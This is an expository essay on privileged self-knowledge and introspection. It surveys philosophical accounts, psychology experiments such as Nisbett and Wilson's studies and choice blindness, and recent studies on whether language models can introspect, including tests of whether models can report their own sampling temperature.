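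Parrott answers that rationality in his sense requires little. Ana needn't remember why she thinks the shop is closed, or ever have deliberated about it. She only has to treat her belief as supported by good reasons. This reply is fair for most everyday beliefs, but the case of the man with the locks shows how a belief can survive a change of judgement. Parrott says such a belief has become irrational, though the man himself may still be rational overall.

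Philosophers can also make self-knowledge easier by changing what counts as a belief. Declan Smithies argues that it is always irrational to believe something like "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is", and that a rational thinker must therefore know all her beliefs to avoid this error. To explain how she could, he defines believing something as being disposed to judge it true when one consciously considers it. On this definition, the man does not believe that his neighbourhood is unsafe. His nervous glances must be signs of something else, and his judgement is a poor guide to what that is.

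According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the difficulty is to set a standard of rationality high enough to exclude self-blindness but low enough for real people to meet. Appeals to agency are also limited, because they apply only to attitudes based on reasons. Ana's headache isn't based on reasons, and she can't get rid of it by deciding that it is unjustified, yet she knows about it better than Ben does.

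### Does control give knowledge?

Knowledge usually requires that a person's belief depend on the facts. Ana knows where her dog is only if she would have believed something different had the dog been elsewhere. In theories of agency the dependence seems to run the other way, because the person controls the state she knows about. But controlling something isn't enough for knowing about it. Ben can set the heating in his flat from abroad without knowing how warm the flat is, because the boiler may have failed. To know the temperature through his control, he would have to know what setting he chose and have some assurance that the heating works. Likewise, to know her belief by making up her mind, Ana must know what she has concluded, and her conclusion must actually settle what she believes. Peacocke's administrator didn't meet this last condition, because she judged foreign degrees to be as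 good as those from her own country but didn't believe it.

Burge's appeal to responsibility has the same problem. A night watchman has a duty to know who is in the building, but having the duty doesn't give him that knowledge. Burge could reply that he is explaining a right to rely on one's judgements, and that critical reasoning would be impossible without this right. Even if people have the right, it doesn't explain why their judgements are so often correct, or why Ana's are correct more often than Ben's.

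Victoria McGeer's version comes closest to explaining this. She thinks that when people ascribe attitudes to themselves, they commit themselves to acting accordingly, and then they "make them make sense". If Ana tells Ben that she wants to go to the beach, she has a reason to go when she gets the chance, since he will expect it. Ben can't make his statements about her true in this way, so she has an advantage in predicting what she will do. The commitment is practical and doesn't require her to be especially rational. But it makes her accurate mainly about what happens after she speaks. If Ben asks whether she wanted to go yesterday, she can't make her answer true by what she does now.

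## Experiments on how well people know their own minds

Suppose psychologists want to test whether Ana knows her own mind better than Ben knows it. Ana and Ben must both make the same kind of judgment about her state of mind, and the psychologists need a way to tell who is right. Most of the famous experiments don't include an observer like Ben. They show that people make mistakes about themselves, which counts against infallibility, but Ana could make many mistakes and still be more accurate than Ben.

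### Stockings, detergent and two cords

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers were asked to pick the best-quality pair from a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

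In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some learned "ocean-moon", which was meant to make them think of Tide when the experimenters later asked for the name of a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

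When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. But their answers corresponded poorly to the real effects. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of the number who had been influenced. The results ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the estimate.

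In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had found it, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees.

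After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Even they may have been guessing. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and the moving cord hadn't.

People can also report influences that don't exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage. But 86% of those who had read the description said it made the passage more moving.

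Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. They also point out that a hidden influence may be only one cause among several. A student who explained her answer "Tide" by saying she liked the box may have been partly right, if it took both the box and the word "ocean" to bring Tide to mind. And some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly.

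### What an onlooker would have said

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people usually explain their own reactions by working out what would plausibly cause such reactions. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that his six worst enemies weren't there. If so, someone who wasn't at the party should be able to explain his enjoyment about as well as he can.

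To test this, they described the word-pair study to people who hadn't taken part and asked how likely each pair was to bring the target word to mind. These guesses correlated positively with the students' reports about what had influenced them. Both the guesses and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the real effects.

Nisbett and Wilson report a more thorough comparison by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Versions of the file differed in whether they described her as attractive, mentioned superb academic results, said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident. The experimenters also told some readers that they would meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of the five facts had affected each rating. The experimenters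 asked observers who hadn't seen the file how facts like these would affect their own ratings.

The table gives the correlations. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
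| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers did just as well, and their answers had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. Neither group was very accurate about what had affected the other three ratings. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same common theories about what affects people's opinions.

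*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that agreement between subjects and observers is a confounded test of whether the subjects have access to their own processes. Two people can reach the same answer by different methods. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared method, which is why a teacher suspects copying when two pupils make the same unusual errors, but not when both get everything right. The results for liking, sympathy and flexibility therefore support Nisbett and Wilson's explanation more than the 0.99 for intelligence does. However, the 1981 paper also argues that subjects may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected, and such cues could lead both groups into the same mistakes.

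Another problem is that these correlations compare group averages. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and all the readers reported their own reaction correctly. The average effect and the average reported effect would both be zero. Observers who all said that coffee makes no difference would match both averages without knowing how any particular reader had reacted. Critics who reanalysed the data argued that the readers did have some access to what had influenced them.

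Nisbett and Wilson suggest a better test for people who make many similar judgements. A stockbroker can say how much weight he gives to a company's earnings, and psychologists can compare his answer with the weight inferred from his actual judgements. They should also ask him how much weight another stockbroker gives to earnings. If his answer about the other stockbroker predicts his own judgements as well as his answer about himself does, his answer about himself is no evidence of special insight.

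### Causes and current states

These experiments mostly test how well people know why they think or do things, whereas Ben wants to know what Ana believes. A shopper who doesn't know why she prefers the stockings on the right may still know that she prefers them. Nisbett and Wilson recognised this difference in 1977. They accepted that a person knows what he is attending to and what his current sensations are, and said that almost all psychologists and philosophers would credit him with more knowledge of his emotions, evaluations and plans than an observer has.

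Peter Carruthers argues that a shopper who explains her choice by saying "I thought this pair was the softest" is wrong about having made that judgement, as well as about what caused her choice. This is possible, but it doesn't follow from the experiment. Perhaps being on the right made the stockings *feel* softer. The shopper would then have judged them the softest, chosen them for that reason, and been wrong only about why they felt softer.

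Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments found an influence of this kind. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrustful of his students. His accent was the same in both, but most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. They said his accent had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made his accent irritating. They were presumably right, though, that it irritated them.

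Some of the older studies that Nisbett and Wilson review do seem to concern current states. Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes, while playing sounds that they took to be their own heartbeats. The "heartbeats" sped up before an electric shock but not at pictures of snakes. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but knew that they weren't heartbeats. But when asked, they reported no less fear of snakes.

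In most of the comparable studies, too, behaviour changed while people's reports of their feelings and motives didn't. Nisbett and Wilson take this to show that people can miss a change in their own attitudes. But someone might be as frightened as before and still go closer to what she feared because her steady heartbeat encouraged her. Her report would then be right, even though her behaviour suggested she was less afraid. To rule this out, psychologists would need a measure of fear that didn't depend on reports or behaviour.

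Michael Gazzaniga found some of the most striking mistakes about causes in "split-brain" patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In one case, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on introspection, he showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to the right hemisphere. Asked to choose matching pictures, the patient pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a snow shovel with his left. He explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

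Gazzaniga knew better than the patient why the patient had chosen the shovel, but only because Gazzaniga had arranged the cause himself. Maier had the same advantage over his subjects because he had set the cord moving. An experimenter who plants a hidden cause is in a much better position to explain the resulting behavior than Ben usually is. A friend who came in halfway through and saw only the chicken would probably have explained the choice of shovel as the patient did.

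### What people used to think

Psychologists can check what people say about their past opinions if they recorded those opinions at the time. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 study in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students about 30 social issues, including whether to bus children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the researchers put together groups of three students who agreed about busing and a fourth who was secretly working for the researchers and argued persuasively for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it, and those who had opposed it became much less opposed.

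Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and reminded them that the experimenters would check. Students who hadn't been in a discussion remembered well. Among those who had, the students who originally favoured busing recalled having opposed it, and on average recalled stronger opposition than the students who really had opposed it. None of them said that the discussion had changed their position.

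The students were wrong about what they had thought in the past, but they could still have known exactly what they currently thought about busing. If Ben had a copy of Ana's questionnaire, he would know better than she did what she had thought two weeks earlier, but this shows only that a written record can be more reliable than memory.

Alison Gopnik found similar mistakes in young children and drew a bolder conclusion. Suppose a child sees a sweet box, expects sweets, and opens it to find pencils. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on introspection reports her evidence that children become able to say that they themselves just had such a false belief no earlier than they can say that somebody else has one. The same is true of other mental states, such as desire and pretence.

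Gopnik infers that children develop a theory of how minds work and apply it to themselves as well as to others. In her view, self-knowledge feels direct because people become experts at using the theory. Similarly, a chess expert seems to just see that a move is strong, although that impression depends on years of learning.

This does compare self and other, but the result has a simpler explanation. Children who don't yet understand that beliefs can be false can't ascribe a false belief to anyone, however good their access to their own minds. Nichols and Stich's Monitoring Mechanism wouldn't help them either, because it copies a person's current beliefs, and a child who has seen the pencils now believes the box contains pencils. The transparency method would give the same result, because it tells the child to consider what is in the box.

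Gopnik's evidence therefore counts against the idea that people can simply look up their past beliefs, but it doesn't show that they need a theory to know their present ones. She allows that people may have direct access to some evidence about their own minds, which would explain how they can draw conclusions about themselves while sitting still and saying nothing.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

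In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice, but for three of the pairs he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. This experiment started research into *choice blindness*.

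According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and by the end of the experiment they still hadn't noticed 70%. Many people explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he had chosen the woman in the photo he was holding because he loved blondes, when he had actually chosen a woman with dark hair. Other people mentioned features found only in the face they had actually chosen, so they seem to have remembered something of their original reasons.

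*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations given after a swap didn't differ significantly from ordinary ones in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were. This may mean that people also construct their ordinary explanations afterwards, but the evidence is weak because true and invented explanations can sound alike.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues later found the same effect when people chose jams by taste or teas by smell, and when they gave moral opinions. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that poor memory alone isn't enough to cause the effect. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) presents evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that some people notice swaps without saying so. If so, their silence doesn't prove that they were fooled.

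The original experiment didn't ask an onlooker to say which face the person had chosen or why, so it doesn't show whether an onlooker would have done better than the person. It also tests what people know about a choice they have already made, not about their present preference. A man explaining why he likes the face in his hand looks at it as he talks, and may come to like it as he does so. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people have shown an increased preference for the swapped option within seconds. If the man says "I prefer this one", he may therefore be wrong about what he chose but right about what he prefers now.

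### Confidence judged from inside and outside

Psychologists can compare Ana and Ben directly by asking both how confident Ana is in a decision she has just made. In *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012) showed people two images of striped patches and asked which image contained a patch with higher contrast than the rest. People answered by moving a marble into one of two holes, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. People who were less confident moved more slowly.

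Thirteen people then watched 390 video clips of two other people's hands as they moved the marble, and guessed how confident each person had been. Every clip started shortly before the hand moved, so the observers couldn't tell how long the person had hesitated. Their guesses still correlated with the two people's own confidence ratings. The observers seem to have compared the movements they saw with their own. Those who moved more slowly than the hands in the videos tended to judge the other people more confident than themselves.

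Patel and colleagues compared the observers with the people in the videos by testing how well each group's confidence ratings distinguished correct decisions from incorrect ones. They couldn't use a person's own rating as the standard, because then she could never be wrong. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half, so a score of 0.5 is chance. The observers scored above chance, but the two people in the videos scored higher when rating themselves. However, two people is a very small sample, and the observers saw only their hands.

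In *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested women in pairs and analysed the results of 48. One woman, the agent, heard two tones, decided which was higher and rated her confidence from 1 to 4. The other, the observer, watched her and guessed her rating. In some trials the observer heard the tones too, and in others she wore soundproof headphones. Finally, each woman watched a silent video of herself doing the task and judged how confident she had been.

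| Who judged the agent's confidence | What she had to go on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, while doing the task | The tones and her own decision | 0.60 |
| The other woman | The tones and the sight of the agent | 0.59 |
| The other woman | Only the sight of the agent | 0.53 |
| The agent, watching herself later | Only the silent video | 0.53 |

In Vuillaume and colleagues' experiment, observers who heard the tones did as well as the agent, while those who couldn't hear them did worse, but no worse than women watching themselves on video. The researchers write at one point that women tracked their own confidence better than someone else's from sight alone, but their analysis found no difference. They conclude that people can read another person's confidence as accurately as they judge their own.

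This conclusion is too strong, because the score measures how well the ratings distinguish correct decisions from mistakes. An observer who hears the tones can decide for herself which is higher. If she sees the agent press the wrong key, she can give a low rating, even if the agent felt sure. Her good score would come from knowing about the tones rather than from knowing how confident the agent was. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* shows that observers use this sort of cue. When people watched someone name the emotion on a face, they judged that person more confident both when the answer was correct and when it came quickly.

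A different result in Vuillaume and colleagues' paper suggests that observers knew much less about the agent's confidence itself. When the agent's confidence rating rose by one point, the guess of an observer who could hear the tones rose by only about a fifth of a point. By this measure, the agent seems to know her own confidence far better than the observer does, but using this measure means assuming that her rating was right, which the comparison was supposed to test.

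Simine Vazire (2010) compared people's ratings of their own character with their friends' ratings of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on introspection cites her work among research suggesting that people sometimes know their own traits poorly. But philosophers don't generally think that people introspect their traits. Whether Ana is generous depends on what she does over many years, and Ben may judge that better than she does. He could know that she is less generous than she thinks and still have to ask her what she believes about the shop.

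### Nothing to check the answers against

Psychologists have no independent way to check people's reports of many mental states, which is known as the *calibration problem*. By contrast, one can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on introspection notes that no measure of behaviour or physiology is generally thought able to override a person's report that she is in pain. Suppose Ana says that her head hurts, but a scan shows none of the brain activity that usually accompanies pain. Researchers identified that activity partly by asking people when they were in pain, so it would be odd to trust the scan over her report without a further reason.

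Psychologists have tried to measure attitudes indirectly instead of relying on self-report. In the Implicit Association Test, a person might press one key for either a dark-skinned face or a pleasant word, and another key for either a light-skinned face or an unpleasant word. White participants tend to respond more slowly to this pairing than to the reverse, which many psychologists interpret as a negative attitude or association. People's scores often don't match what they say about their attitudes, which might mean they don't know their own prejudices.

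It might also mean that they know and don't want to say. The test is also controversial, because people's scores change from one occasion to the next and don't predict behaviour well. Even if it were reliable, it might measure something other than belief. Tamar Gendler thinks such tests measure "aliefs", automatic reactions that are less rational than beliefs. If she is right, people with biased scores could correctly say that they believe all races are equal. Whether a biased score shows that someone is mistaken about their beliefs therefore depends partly on what a belief is, as in the case of Cora's attitude to blue-eyed people.

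Eric Schwitzgebel questions how well people know their own conscious experience, the area where their self-knowledge has seemed most secure. He argues that most people are badly mistaken about their peripheral vision, because they think they see a large part of the scene clearly but experience clarity only in a small area, about one or two degrees across, that moves rapidly with the eyes. He also points out that people disagree about whether they constantly feel their feet in their shoes, and about whether thinking has any feel beyond images and emotions. If everyone's experience is much the same, some of them must be wrong.

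But experiences may differ from person to person, or people may describe the same experience in different words. It is hard to choose between these explanations without an independent measure. The case of peripheral vision is stronger because eyesight tests show how little detail people can pick out away from the centre of their gaze. Someone could still defend the ordinary view by arguing that what people experience may differ from what they can detect.

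Russell Hurlburt has tried to improve the reports themselves. He gives people a beeper that sounds at long, unpredictable intervals during an ordinary day, and they describe what was going through their minds just before the beep. They don't have to watch their thoughts while having them, which might change the thoughts, or remember them for long, and they have less time to make up a theory. The method removes several sources of error, but researchers can't tell how much error remains, because nobody else has a record of what was in the person's mind.

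Other researchers check people's reports by looking for effects that should appear if the reports are true. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism with the view of K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who consider verbal reports valuable when combined with other data. One study that Ericsson and Simon cite asked people whether pairs of letters, such as M and O, were in alphabetical order. Some people reported running through a series of letters in their heads, and the longer the series they reported, the longer they had taken to answer. Those who said the answer came automatically had answered quickly, however far apart the letters were.

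The close fit between people's reports and their reaction times is good evidence that they can report a recent conscious thought accurately, since invented reports would be unlikely to fit so well. But the experiment didn't compare their accuracy with an observer's. Ben could have guessed from the timings that Ana had run through several letters, though he would have had trouble telling which ones.

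The early introspective psychologists relied on agreement to check introspective reports. Different laboratories agreed about how colours vary in hue, saturation and lightness, and about the smallest differences in sensation that people notice, but they couldn't agree about whether people ever think without images. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because everyone might make the same mistake, but it is some reason to trust reports about colour more than reports about the nature of thought.

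Researchers disagree about how much these methods can achieve. Elizabeth Irvine thinks the difficulties are so serious that scientists should stop using the term "consciousness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on introspection, Maja Spener (2024) also stresses the problems with using introspective reports in science but is less pessimistic. Michael Pauen and John-Dylan Haynes recommend combining introspection with external measurements. This would at least reveal where the two conflict, though researchers would still have to decide which to believe.

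### How the accounts fare

The experiments give the most support to accounts based on self-interpretation, but mainly as accounts of how people know the *causes* of what they think and do. Readers of the job application who misjudged what had affected them made much the same mistakes as people who had never seen it, as one would expect if both groups were applying common theories about people. No experiment of this kind shows that Ana has to interpret herself to know that she believes the shop is closed.

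A difference between causes and states would also help inner sense theorists answer Carruthers, who asks when people use an inner sense and when they interpret themselves. They could say that people detect their current attitudes but have to work out where those attitudes came from. This answer is principled but incomplete, because Katherine had to interpret her thoughts and feelings to find out whether she wanted another child, even though a desire is a state.

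Defenders of the no-inference account point out that Ana isn't aware of inferring what she believes. The experiments weaken this argument. The people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies also felt they were reporting their reasons directly, but at least some of them were probably guessing from general theories. If people can fail to notice an inference about why they chose some stockings, Ana could fail to notice one about her belief, though the experiments don't show that she makes one.

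The study with the tones suggests that a person's advantage may depend more on what information she has than on whose mind it is. Once the observer could hear the tones, she scored as well as the agent, and the agent lost her advantage when she had only a silent video. We would expect this if the agent judged her confidence partly by how different the tones sounded, much as Evans thought people answer questions about their beliefs by considering the world. But an inner sense theorist can accept the result too. The tones might determine how confident the agent is, and she might then detect that confidence through an inner sense.

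The video study also bears on Ryle's suggestion that people know themselves better because they are always present. The women in the study were about 21 years old and had met their partners only for the experiment, yet they were no better at reading their own confidence from a video than at reading their partners' confidence. Ryle could reply that people rarely see their own faces while making decisions, so they have little practice at reading themselves from outside.

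None of these studies varied the number of causal steps between a state and a person's report of it while keeping everything else the same, so they can't test the causal-shortness account. They also do little to test constitutive accounts, which concern a rational thinker's present beliefs and don't require her to know what caused them. The students who misremembered their views on busing still had no apparent difficulty saying what they thought about it that day.

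## Conditions a non-human system would have to meet

Researchers testing a machine can't assume, as psychologists can with people, that it has beliefs and knows what the word "believe" means. Suppose Ben asks a language model whether the shop is closed, and it answers "Yes, because it's Sunday". He then asks whether it believes that the shop is closed, and it answers "Yes, I do". A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it writes by making one such prediction after another. Its training text contains many statements by people about what they believe, so it could produce the second answer without having any beliefs, or without being able to detect the beliefs it has.

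### What the accounts would require

Philosophers developed the accounts in the earlier sections to explain human self-knowledge. The conditions below are inferences from those accounts, and philosophers who hold the accounts might not accept every condition. The conditions also apply to animals, but an animal has to show what it knows through its behavior.

An inner sense theorist would require a language model to have a reliable monitor, a mechanism that takes some of the model's internal states as input and produces mostly correct representations of them. These internal states are the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute from the text it receives to produce the next word.

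On the causal-shortness account, the model would also need a shorter route to its own states than anyone else has. Engineers can easily remove this advantage by training a *probe*, a small program that reads a feature off the activations at one layer. The probe's route is shorter because the model's own report has to pass through all the later layers, but this doesn't show that the probe's readings are more accurate.

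An acquaintance theorist would require conscious experience, for which nobody has an agreed test.

A defender of the no-inference account would require that the model not base its reports on reading its own output. If a model writes a paragraph and then works out from the paragraph what state it was in, it is doing what Ben does with Ana's shopping bag. Even if it couldn't reread its output, it might still infer the answer from the wording of the question or from general descriptions of language models in its training text.

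Ryle and Carruthers can allow privileged self-knowledge to rest on inference, as long as the system has evidence that others can't get. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user may never see it. This is rather like Ryle's silent monologue. But the company that runs the model can usually read the reasoning, even if Ben can't.

Byrne's account seems to demand the least. The system must have beliefs and tend to follow his rule, "p, so I believe that p". A simple program could follow the rule by printing "I believe that the shop is closed" whenever its database contains "the shop is closed". Having beliefs is harder. The rule guarantees a true conclusion because nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing it, but a language model writing as Sherlock Holmes can go from "the butler did it" to "I believe that the butler did it" without believing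 anything about a butler.

Constitutive theorists would require a certain kind of rationality. The system would need the concept of belief and would have to revise its beliefs when they conflict or lose their support. If Shoemaker was right, such a system couldn't be self-blind and would need no separate monitor. The system's statements are weak evidence that it meets this condition. A language model may never produce "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is" because people hardly ever write such sentences. It would be stronger evidence if the system, after someone refuted one of its answers, also changed the other answers that depended on the refuted one.

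### Three published definitions

In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) ask what forms introspection could take in any mind, natural or artificial, rather than how it works in people. By their definition, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its current behaviour. Ana would meet this condition if she represented her own doubt about whether the shop was open and this could lead her to phone before setting out.

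Zakharova explains in *Missing the Subject* that the definition requires the states to be mental, which includes beliefs, desires and whatever plays a similar role in a machine, but doesn't require the system to represent them *as* mental. The information has to be able to guide behaviour directly, though it needn't do so every time. The definition allows inference, but Kammerer and Frankish exclude a scientist who learns about her own mind by applying a theory to her behaviour or her brain scans.

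Their definition doesn't compare the system with anyone else, so a system could introspect without having privileged access. In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, Stoljar objects that the definition is too general to mark out a subject for research. Browning and Veit are more sympathetic and offer guidance on method in *Studying introspection in animals and AIs* (2023). Comșa and Shanahan report that Browning and Veit suggest considering what a system's designers built it to do. For example, a robot with social goals might need to examine its own states to understand people.

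Comșa and Shanahan propose that a language model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They write "internal" rather than "mental" to avoid implying consciousness. In late 2024 they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six plausible steps, and the last included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They conclude that the description most likely imitated what human writers say about their work. Nothing suggests that the process that produced the poem also caused the description, so the description wasn't introspective.

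*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a causal link is too weak a condition for introspection. Suppose someone takes Ana's temperature while she is asleep and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, and she correctly says that she has a fever. Her fever caused the reading, and the reading caused her report, so this would count as introspection on Comșa and Shanahan's definition. But anyone else could have read the thermometer just as well, so Ana had no privileged access to her fever.

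Song and colleagues therefore define introspection as a process that yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. Running a process on a slower machine doesn't change the amount of computation. The process can be fallible. They also suggest that one might exclude very low-level states, so that a model with a shortcut to the value of a single neuron wouldn't count as introspecting.

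This is the comparison between Ana and Ben with a limit on how much work Ben may do. It matters in practice because people want to know whether a model is honest or unsure of its answers, and the model's own reports are most useful if they reveal something that an outside check involving the same amount of work would miss.

### Can a model tell its own temperature?

Comșa and Shanahan's main example is *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Song and colleagues' experiments study the same setting. At each step the network gives every possible next word a score. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and picks a word at random according to them. Each word's probability is proportional to *e*^(score/temperature).

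Suppose that only two words can follow "elephants are large", and that "animals" has a score of 2 and "poets" a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "animals" 88% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 98% of the time, and at 2 only 73%. At 0 it always picks the word with the highest score. Higher temperatures therefore make the text more varied, less predictable and sometimes incoherent.

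Comșa and Shanahan chose this setting because a model has no direct access to it. The setting can change between conversations, so the model can't have learned its current value in training. People have no such setting, so the model can't repeat what they say about themselves.

They tested Gemini 1.0 Pro at a low temperature of 0.5 and a high one of 1.5. When they asked it to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it had none, and sometimes it confused sampling temperature with body temperature. They got better answers by asking it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its temperature from that sentence. At the low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and concluded that its temperature was low. At the high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and concluded that its temperature was high.

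Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the report. They accept that the answers weren't always right, and offer them to illustrate their definition, not as a measurement. In their defence, the method resembles what some philosophers and psychologists think people do. If Carruthers is right, Ana finds out what she has judged by interpreting her own inner speech, and a model could likewise write and interpret its own text in a chain of reasoning the user doesn't see.

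Song and colleagues reply that hiding the text makes no difference, since a third party could also prompt the model for some text and judge the temperature from that. They also suspected that the models were judging how creative a sentence was rather than how randomly its words were chosen. In June 2025 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, three times for each prompt. They asked for a sentence, a "factual" sentence or a "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*).

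All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. Three of them also reported a high temperature more often after writing about an imaginary creature than after writing about elephants.

This result is a problem for Comșa and Shanahan even by their own definition. If a model reports a low temperature after any factual sentence, its report will be true whenever the temperature is low. But it would have given the same report at a high temperature, so the setting did little to cause it. Ana's brain injury similarly made her form the same belief about herself whatever she thought about the shop.

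For their second study, Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and of 1.5 or above. They compared three ways of judging which group a sentence belonged to:

1. The model that wrote the sentence judged its own temperature straight afterwards.
2. The same model received the prompt and the sentence later, as text by some language model, and judged the temperature.
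3. A different model received the same prompt and sentence and judged the temperature.

If a model had privileged access to its temperature, the first method should have been the most accurate. It was no more accurate than the third, and the judgements were no better than chance.

The study therefore found no privileged access to temperature, but it is a weak test of whether these models have privileged access to anything else. Temperature takes effect after the network has computed its scores, so a model might have good access to its own activations but no access to what the software then did with the scores. Song and colleagues mention evidence of privileged access in models that had extra training, and they don't claim that models can never introspect.

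### An observer with a copy

A model could in principle estimate its temperature better than an ordinary reader could. If it had access to the scores it had given each word, it could check how often the software had picked an unlikely one. But an engineer with a copy of the model could run the same text through the copy and make the same estimate from the scores.

The same problem arises for states other than temperature. Engineers can copy a language model exactly, which nobody can do with Ana. Given the same text, the copy does the same calculation as the original, apart from the random choice of words. If the original can report one of its internal states correctly, so can the copy, and Ben can rely on the copy's report. His method is then as reliable as the original's and takes no more computation, apart from the little needed to read the answer. Song and colleagues' definition therefore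 seems to imply that a model would stop introspecting as soon as someone else had a copy of it.

One answer is that having a copy and knowing it is exact counts as special knowledge of the situation, which the definition rules out. This is plausible for a model that a company keeps to itself, but less so for one that anyone can download.

A better answer is that Ben's method includes the process whose privilege is in question. He learns about the original only because the copy can report its own states, just as hearsay about Ana's mind depends on Ana's knowing it. Ben benefits from the copy's introspection, which hardly shows that neither system introspects.

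The copy is also useful only while it matches the original. If the original is in the middle of a private conversation, or if an engineer has altered its activations, a copy that hasn't undergone the same thing may give the wrong answer. Ben has to know that the two still match, but the original doesn't. Suppose Ana had a perfect duplicate who had also just read the sign on the shop door. Ben could find out what Ana believed by asking the duplicate, but if Ana had since seen someone come out with bread, he would make a mistake that Ana's own method would avoid.

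So the copy removes the advantage that Song and colleagues define, at least if their definition is read literally. But Ana would still have privileged access by Byrne's definition, because she would know her own mind better than she knew other people's in general.

Whether a system has privileged access also depends on what information the third party may use. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) limits the third party to the model's input and output texts. It defines a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if an observer who knows only those texts can't reliably work the quantity out, while the model can access it because its internal states encode it. An engineer with a copy of the model has more information than the texts, so the model can have privileged access in this sense even if the engineer can work the quantity out.

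Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model's advantage over someone who sees a single conversation may disappear if that person can question the model repeatedly. Suppose a model correctly reports how heavily it weighs price when choosing between flats. An observer could work this out by giving it a thousand pairs of flats to choose from. Singh and colleagues think that Song and colleagues' third party is allowed to do this, though a thousand choices would normally take far more computation than one report.

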